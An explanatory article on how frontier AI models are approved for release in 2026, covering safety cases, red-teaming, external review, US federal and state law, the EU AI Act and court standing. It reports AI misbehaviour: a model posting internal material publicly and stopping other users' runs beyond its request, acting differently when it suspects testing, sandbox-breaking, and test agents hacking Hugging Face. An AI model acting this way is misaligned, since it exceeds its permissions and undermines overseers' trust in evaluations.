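# Adversarial challenge in safety approvals for frontier AI models

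## What is a safety sign-off for an AI model, and what counts as challenging it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety sign-off is the decision, made before a company puts a new model to use, that the model is safe enough. The person who decides usually works for the developer and follows the developer's own safety framework, a company-wide policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what precautions they require. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI. The frameworks have also influenced legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

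### From training to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model went through most of the usual steps, in which a developer trains a model on a very large body of data, trains it further to act as an assistant, and saves versions of it ("snapshots") along the way. During this training, Anthropic's staff saw signs of a large jump in ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, the company then held a 24-hour review for the first time before letting staff use an early version widely.

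Specialists in alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend), interpretability (reading its internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and staff began using the model on 24 February.

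The review missed the most serious problems that followed. Over the next weeks, staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, the model posted internal material on a public web page. In another, a researcher asked it to stop a single test run, and it stopped every other user's similar runs despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. It believes the risk was manageable and plans to repeat the 24-hour check for future models.

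Slower tests ran before the April announcement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, divides such work into two stages. Capability assessments establish whether a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially helping to make a biological weapon. If it can, mitigation assessments establish whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its own assessment.

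Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out the risks its models pose and why it accepts them. Its report on Mythos Preview addresses one threat, that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. For the model as a whole, the company's experts wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety framework, made the final determination that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic says this took judgment calls because the model had reached the ceiling of many objectively scored tests.

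Even so, the company gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, a restriction that its framework had not required. In June it released a successor, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands risky requests in fields such as biology and hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5, released alongside it, is the same underlying model in another configuration. The arrangement was still in place with the 5.2 versions in November. Anyone may use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. A sign-off therefore applies to a model with particular safeguards and particular users.

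### Internal use, public release and certification

Approving a model for internal use and approving it for public release are separate decisions. Anthropic, for example, was using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before announcing it, and its rules for the two decisions differ. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires it to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the company has 30 days to do so from the point at which it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than its predecessors. Staff are already using the model by then, so anyone who waits for the published analysis can object to continued internal use but has little chance to challenge the decision to begin it.

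Certification is a separate process in which a body other than the developer formally states that a product meets a set standard. An outside test is not certification, though the two are easily confused. The groups that tested Mythos Preview supplied findings, and Anthropic decided what to conclude from them. The Frontier Model Forum says explicitly that such assessments complement a company's internal process rather than replace it. Under a licensing regime, the regulator would decide. The next section examines how close the US review process of 2026 comes to licensing.

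### The safety case

Some developers and researchers want the written judgment to take a stricter form, the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case has an objective (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator rules on it. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

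Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos Preview and new biological weapons was not a formal safety case, but one can lay it out as a small one:

- Claim: the model does not give a moderately resourced team the ability to develop weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.
- Evidence: in a trial, biology PhD graduates drew up attack scenarios with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones.
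- Argument: if graduates with the model still fall short of experts, the model has not replaced the missing expertise.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step of such an argument. One candidate is that the trial used an earlier snapshot with its safeguards removed, which might have been less able than the released model. Anthropic answers that the two performed comparably on automated tests. A second candidate, which is harder to dismiss, is that the claim concerns teams that may have experts behind them, while the trial measured graduates. Anthropic admits it is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. This second doubt stays open until someone adds evidence or narrows the claim.

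Safety cases come from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the practice. In aviation, they argue, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. AI safety cases tend to begin once the model exists and argue that nobody found a problem with it. The danger is "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already taken. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, raise a newer concern that people under time pressure, using AI to draft their documents, can produce a coherent case that nobody properly understands. Buhl and colleagues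 acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A safety case does, however, give a challenger a list of specific steps to attack.

### Attacking the model and attacking the argument

A challenger can attack the model, by trying to make it misbehave (for example, by getting past its safeguards or having it take a forbidden action), or attack the safety argument, by asking whether the test results, taken at face value, support the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders test the model with their own methods, and "confirmation", in which they check the developer's work and reasoning. Attacking the model requires access to it and skill at breaking it, while attacking the argument requires documents and people who know how test results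 can be misleading.

The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows that an attack on a model can fail even when the argument for its safety has a weakness. The model refused to help steal weights, even under pressure. The weak point was the inference from a day of mostly short tests to weeks of long, autonomous work on live systems, which a critic could have found without prompting the model. Conversely, a trick that defeats a model's refusals doesn't undermine a safety case that rests on the model being unable to do the harmful thing at all. Someone who only reads the documents will also miss a bug in the test software that anyone re-running the test might find.

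Nearly all behavioural evidence is now open to the doubt that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. Using a new method of reading the model's internal states, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models voice this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that the company believes this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. More attacks of the same kind will not resolve the doubt, because it concerns how much good behaviour under attack is worth as evidence.

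### The ladder of challenge

Challengers differ in how they get in, what they can look at and whether anyone owes them a reply.

| Challenger | Who picks the challenger | What the challenger may see | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | The developer | Nearly everything, including versions without safeguards | Managers, under the company's own rules |
| Invited external reviewer | The developer | Whatever the developer shares, usually in confidence | Nobody, unless a contract or policy provides for it |
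| Uninvited critic | Nobody; critics appoint themselves | Published documents and public products | Nobody |
| Party to a formal hearing | Outsiders apply, and the licensing body admits those who meet its rules | The application file and whatever else the rules open up | The applicant responds; the licensing body rules |
| Plaintiff in court | Outsiders sue, and a judge decides whether they may | Public material, then internal records if the case gets far enough | The defendant responds; the judge rules |

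A red team is a group whose job is to attack its own side's product or plan. Of all challengers, it sees the most and is the least independent. Anthropic also gives some protection to dissent among its wider staff. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, and the company has committed to investigating complaints that it has broken its framework and to protecting the people who make them.

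An external reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that examines its safety claim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the 5.2 models before release, as did Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a *Financial Times* report that two months earlier Anthropic declined to submit that model to the institute while granting access to similar American organisations. It was the first time the company had left the institute out. Even a government body that reviews by invitation relies on the developer to grant access to each new model.

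Anthropic has accepted some limits on its control over reviews of its risk reports, as opposed to tests of its models. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company's mission, has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes). Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly unredacted report and may publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a full review only when a report covers models that greatly accelerate AI research and its public version omits important information. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, and that period can start after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. The policy's section on external review does not require the company to reply to the findings.

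Uninvited critics work from what the developer chooses to publish, which can be extensive, and the developer can ignore them even when they are right. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic's framework with its system card and argues that the company broke its own publication rule. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's decision that the 5.2 models do not cross its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. He relies on a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, though he concedes that the figure refers to a different internal model.

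In a formal hearing, however, a challenger can force a decision on its objections. In American nuclear licensing, an outside party may ask to join as an intervenor, with the right to contest the licence. It must submit specific, supported objections, called contentions, and the licensing board must decide each one it admits. A plaintiff in court can also force a ruling, and sometimes the disclosure of internal records. But both routes usually require standing, the legal right to bring a challenge, which usually requires a concrete stake in the outcome. Even a well-founded general worry about AI may not be enough.

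### Adversarial and inquisitorial review

Review is adversarial when someone has the task of showing that the safety claim is wrong. In inquisitorial review, a neutral examiner gathers and tests the evidence, without opposing parties. The terms come from the courts. In an English or American trial each side makes its own case, while a French investigating judge assembles the file, including evidence that favours the accused. Either kind of review can occur at several levels of the ladder. A red team employed by the developer is adversarial if it is assigned to show that the safety claim is wrong. A government institute that only measures what a model can do is closer to inquisitorial, even if its results are unwelcome.

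An adversarial reviewer may go beyond separate defeaters and write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system has not been shown to be safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review that did this. Not all safety engineers welcome counter-cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected a similar idea, the "risk case", which some AI researchers now want to place alongside the safety case.

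### What "reliable" means

A sign-off process can make two kinds of error. A false approval passes a model that is not safe enough, and a false objection delays or blocks one that is. A reliable process makes few errors of either kind, and its decision-makers express confidence that matches their evidence. Both kinds of error have to count, because a board could avoid every false approval by rejecting every model.

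To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that 5 models in 100 are unsafe, and that a new right to object cuts the share of unsafe models that are approved from 20% to 10% but raises the share of safe models that are held up from 5% to 15%. Per 100 models, the change prevents 0.5 false approvals and adds 9.5 false objections, so it is worth having if a false approval does more than 19 times the harm of a false objection. That could easily be the case if a false approval leads to a catastrophe and a false objection to a month's delay, but it might not be if the false approval leads to a minor fault and the false objection to the loss of a useful medical tool.

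Nobody has real figures of this kind for frontier models, and they would be hard to collect. A false approval becomes visible only if harm follows and someone traces it to the model. A false objection is even harder to detect, because if a model is never deployed, nobody can observe whether it would have caused harm. People can also disagree about the standard itself. Whether the February decision to let Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview was a false approval depends on whether "safe enough" allows for a few dozen incidents that the company could contain.

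A developer's confidence in its safety claims is also hard to check. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues instead set a numerical limit. They treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more reaches one in ten million per year. No test available today could confirm that a frontier model stays below that limit, but a challenger would at least know what the developer was claiming.

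## Who approves frontier models in 2026, and who may object?

No American or European law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, so they normally decide for themselves. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models three days after their release, and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Anyone who wants to object effectively to such decisions needs the right to advance notice, reasons, a hearing at which to reply, and an appeal to someone other than the person who made the decision. Members of the public have almost none of these rights over frontier models, and even developers have few under the American federal review.

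### The federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its unusual hacking ability. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests to determine whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose some of those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

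The 30 days come before the early release to partners, and the order sets no waiting period before public release. Its threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

Participation is voluntary. By its terms, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, or give anyone a right enforceable in court. Developers therefore cannot rely on it to demand reasons for a designation, or critics to demand a review if they think the NSA has set the threshold too high.

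The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. They reportedly finished in early August, and the White House declined to publish the result. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that at that point about 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. An outsider would therefore have to contest a federal assessment without seeing the standard, the evidence or the conclusion.

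### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company by letter to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the stated grounds as national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone for nineteen days.

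The legal basis was export control law, which restricts foreign access to sensitive technology, rather than the executive order signed ten days earlier. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the industry had no sign that the government might use this power on a released model. Anthropic says officials had already helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe. The jailbreak claim came from another private company, and the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert report. Anthropic got the order lifted through private talks. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which send more requests to weaker models.

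On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

Anthropic received an order and negotiated its way out of it, with no set procedure for either side to follow. Its customers had less recourse. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a supplier they depended on. People who thought Fable too dangerous to bring back also had no way to contest its return. Outsiders cannot judge whether the shutdown was a false objection or whether lifting it was a false approval, because the government published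 neither its evidence about the jailbreak nor the standard the repaired model had to meet.

### Is this licensing?

Critics on the left and the right think the government is now in effect licensing frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step did. It thinks OpenAI agreed to the request of 26 June because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Cato Institute considers the informal process worse than formal licensing. Although it dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval system, it argues that the agency must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that a vetting regime set up by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals.

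The two groups want different remedies. Cato considers approval before release the wrong approach to AI in general, and asks Congress for clear rules limited to significant risks. The Center for American Progress would let Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries about abuse. It gives a hypothetical example in which an administration, acting under secret rules, gives one party's national committee early access to a new model and refuses the other's. No evidence has emerged that this happened.

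"Licensing" describes the pressure on developers better than it describes the procedure. Under a licensing system, a company may not sell its product until the regulator approves it, whereas Anthropic launched Fable 5 and had to withdraw it three days later. The evidence is also limited to two episodes within a month, only one of which involved a legal order. OpenAI may well have complied out of fear, but it publicly attributed the delay to its continuing work with the government. The critics have a stronger case on appeals, because a developer cannot show that its model meets the government's criteria if the government withholds them.

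There is a reasonable case for the review itself, which De Mooy accepts despite her criticism. She says governments have for decades examined technologies with both civilian and military uses before release, and that models that are very good at hacking belong in that category. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the review could catch weaknesses and routes to abuse earlier. It also warns that the review could be too weak, because developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may not be long enough. The government would also be collecting sensitive details about many models in one place, which would attract attackers.

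A government can keep its test methods secret without keeping everything else secret. De Mooy draws a comparison with export controls on encryption and computer chips, where the government has long published the technical thresholds that bring a product under the rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, she proposes a public trigger for review, a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model by default, a written rationale for each outcome, and an appeal to a different government authority. Her proposal mostly protects developers. It would give better information to someone who believes the government is about to clear an unsafe model, but no right to be heard.

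Congress has considered putting such a system into law. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier models. Like several earlier rules, it sets a threshold based on the computation used in training, in this case 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy thinks such a figure works as a first screen but poorly as a definition of risk, since later training that uses less computation can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed the measure as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment.

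### Who signs inside the company

Where the government does not intervene, a few senior people at the developer decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, from February 2026, adds the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when a major reason for going ahead is that the model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose. A company under competitive pressure might accept that argument too easily, so it makes sense to involve people who do not run the business.

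OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold of dangerous ability. The company may then make the model generally available only after one of its governance bodies has judged the safety case adequate. Of the three frameworks, this one comes closest to requiring a formal ruling on a safety case, though the company that writes the safety case also employs the people who judge it.

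None of the three frameworks gives an outside reviewer a veto. OpenAI and Google DeepMind largely decide for themselves when to bring in external evaluators, and Anthropic requires a full external review only in the narrow circumstances described in the previous section. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to investigate when staff report a suspected breach of the company's framework, but such a report does not automatically stop a release at either company.

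### What the states let outsiders do

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California made them legal duties with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

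Outsiders have a small role in this. Concerned individuals can report safety incidents to the state, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and that only the state's attorney general can sue to recover it. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, however, can sue the company themselves and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

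Lawmakers weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The first public test of California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding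 their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

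The Midas Project could make the first half of its case from published documents alone. The second half, whether the model really lacked autonomy, was harder for outsiders to settle. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks unaided. Both points are fair, but neither establishes what this model could do, so it matters a great deal who had the burden of proof. OpenAI's substitute tests look thin if it had to show that the model lacked autonomy, but a ranking of a different model is not enough if the Midas Project had to show that this one was autonomous.

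No ruling or other outcome is publicly known. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the Midas Project cannot seek the penalty itself. The complaint also shows how much the law depends on what a company writes in its own safety plan, since a plan with fewer commitments gives the company less to violate. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, noted that a developer may choose its plan and change it as needed, so long as it neither violates the plan nor lies about it.

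SB 53 also has gaps in what it covers. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's test agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack, citing the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on the cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

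New York followed California with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition of later amendments. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the attorney general can begin bringing enforcement actions and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will begin overseeing developers. The legislature had included independent audits, but negotiators removed them after heavy industry lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The law also lacks whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

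Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each year an outside auditor must check whether a developer has followed its own framework. Employees can make anonymous reports within the company and receive monthly updates on the status of their reports. Such an auditor could in principle have settled what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the audit does not cover whether the framework itself was strict enough.

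### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

European users lost access to Fable 5 in June because of an American decision in which they had no say. Europe's AI Act of 2024 doesn't require approval before a frontier model's release either, but it gives outsiders several formal ways to complain. Unlike the American review, Europe's rules rest on a published law, a difference that RUSI's commentary calls "arguably the heart of the matter".

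Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, a body that checks product safety. The complainant needs no personal stake. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to rule on it. The route is indirect for frontier models because the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models under the Act. A national authority can ask the Commission to step in.

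Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain more directly. Article 89 lets these "downstream providers", as the Act calls them, lodge a reasoned complaint that the model's developer has broken the rules. A firm that sells hospital software built on Fable could use it, but a patient whose hospital runs the software would have to go through the national authority. Such firms often know a good deal about how a model behaves in practice, but they may be reluctant to complain because their business depends on its developer.

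A third route is through a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but it may demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ultimately require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

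The developer has firmer rights than any of these challengers. The Commission must normally give reasons and let the developer reply before it imposes a measure, and the developer can then challenge the measure in the EU's courts. The Act also provides for appeals against decisions by notified bodies, the private or public organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical products. Those appeals have little bearing on the release of a frontier model, because notified bodies do not approve general-purpose models.

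The EU's 2025 Code of Practice provides for external testing. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. The main exceptions are models that are similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, and cases where the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. According to RUSI's commentary, the arrangement is weak because the code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and developers hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. Evaluators can report a problem but have no power to delay the release.

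The table sets out the position of each decision-maker in December 2026.

| Decision-maker | What it decides | What the developer can do | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | Whether to use or release a model | Decide, and change its own framework | Staff can report breaches; invited reviewers can comment; the public has no formal role |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Whether a model is "covered", and with the developer who gets early access | Take part or decline; the order creates no enforceable right to reasons, a hearing or an appeal | Nothing under the order |
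| US Commerce Department under export controls | Whether foreign nationals may use a model | In June 2026, negotiate in private | In June 2026, nothing formal; customers had no notice |
| California's attorney general under SB 53 | Whether to sue a developer for breaking the law or its own framework | Defend itself in court | Anyone can report an incident; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation |
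| New York's attorney general under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whether to sue a developer | Defend itself in court | Raise concerns informally; the law has no whistleblower provisions |
| Independent auditors in Illinois, from January 2027 | Whether a developer has followed its framework | Write the framework that the auditor applies | Employees can report anonymously and receive monthly updates |
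| European Commission, through the AI Office | Whether to investigate, fine or restrict | Receive reasons, reply and go to court | Downstream providers can complain; the scientific panel can send alerts; others can complain to national authorities |
| Notified bodies in the EU | Whether certain high-risk systems get a certificate | Appeal | The Act provides for an appeal procedure without specifying who may use it |

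## Can outsiders take a release decision to court?

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products out of the state until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures, which would in effect have suspended OpenAI's own safety sign-off. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), dismissed the suit that September because Hunt lacked standing, so it did not consider whether the products were safe. Federal courts are likely to turn away most plaintiffs like him for the same reason. State courts can be more open, and the two most ambitious attempts so far, both from the autumn of 2026, are in California and Florida.

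### Injury, causation and redress

Standing in federal court derives from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits those courts to genuine "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff must show three things:

- Injury: the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a real harm that affects them personally.
- Causation: the harm is fairly traceable to what the defendant did.
- Redress: a court order would probably remedy or prevent the harm.

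The judge found that Hunt had not shown an injury, for two reasons. First, the harms he alleged were speculative. She emphasised the words "could", "may" and "potential" in his complaint, which said that jobs could disappear, the tourism industry faced potential disruption and AI systems may misrepresent Hawaiian culture. A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", she wrote, though the Supreme Court has elsewhere accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, a somewhat lower bar. Second, the harms were not personal to Hunt, since he would suffer them no differently from anyone else in Hawaii.

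Hunt argued that his years of work on AI policy gave him a stake. The court disagreed, citing a 1988 appeal decision that had dismissed a plaintiff's computer expertise as irrelevant. This rule can exclude the people best able to find a defeater in a safety argument, who are often specialists with no personal stake in it. Someone with an obvious stake may not know where the argument is weak. They can hire specialists as expert witnesses, but the specialists cannot bring the case themselves.

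He also failed to show that a ruling in his favor would redress the harm he alleged, because competitors could have kept offering comparable systems in Hawaii even if OpenAI had left. The same objection applies to almost any challenge to a single company's release.

The order contains little about causation, which would probably be the main obstacle in a case about misuse. If a terrorist used a model to help make a weapon, the harm would also depend on the terrorist's own choices and access to materials, and a rival's model might have worked just as well. Judges are reluctant to attribute a harm to a defendant when it depends on other people's independent decisions.

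The court let Hunt try again, so he filed an amended complaint and asked for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). On 9 October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI's response a week later is the last publicly reported step. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that the company again called the harms speculative and said that barring it from Hawaii would not prevent them.

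Federal judges have been just as strict about more ordinary harms from AI. In a 2024 copyright case, news publishers said that ChatGPT had plagiarised articles in the past and would probably reproduce theirs without the proper copyright information. The judge thought the chance remote and found that the publishers lacked standing, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2024). In July 2026 a California federal court rejected a complaint that Google's Gemini, switched on by default in Gmail, "could have" gleaned users' financial and medical details. The legal blog Inside Class Actions concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did.

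Plaintiffs who have already suffered harm are in a better position, though mainly to win compensation. Hunt's Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, cites rulings from the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii to support holding technology companies liable for defective designs. The plaintiffs in one of them, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), were parents whose sons had died in a car crash. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026, could also easily show a past injury, but to block OpenAI's next model it would have to show that it was likely to be harmed again.

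### Objecting to a regulator's approval

Hunt sued a private company because no public body had approved ChatGPT. Even if a regulator had approved it, he might not have been able to challenge that decision in court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a challenge to the Food and Drug Administration's conditions for using mifepristone, an abortion drug. The agency had relaxed those conditions in 2016 and 2021, eventually dropping the requirement to collect the drug in person. Doctors who opposed abortion and neither prescribed nor used the drug argued that they would have to treat women with complications.

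In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed abortion lacked standing to challenge the FDA's looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. Federal law already protected them from having to take part in abortions against their conscience, and the prospect of lost time and money was too remote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that, under the doctors' theory, any doctor who treated asthma could sue if the government relaxed pollution limits for power plants. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital doctor who challenged the release of a model that might help someone create a pathogen.

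A company that a regulator turns down does not have this difficulty, because it has lost the right to sell its product. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the lawsuits that an American licensing system for AI models might provoke, including claims that it violates free speech, exceeds an agency's powers or denies developers a fair procedure. They conclude that such a system could survive if Congress created it, partly because the approval process would give developers legal safeguards.

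Courts can therefore correct false objections more easily than false approvals, and an agency that expects lawsuits mainly from rejected applicants has a reason to favour approval. One exception is the export control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. It exempts most decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so even the developer would have had trouble contesting that order.

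### When a risk counts as an injury

A plaintiff who fears a future catastrophe can argue that exposure to the risk is itself an injury, even if the catastrophe never happens. Lawyers call this probabilistic injury, and some courts have accepted the argument.

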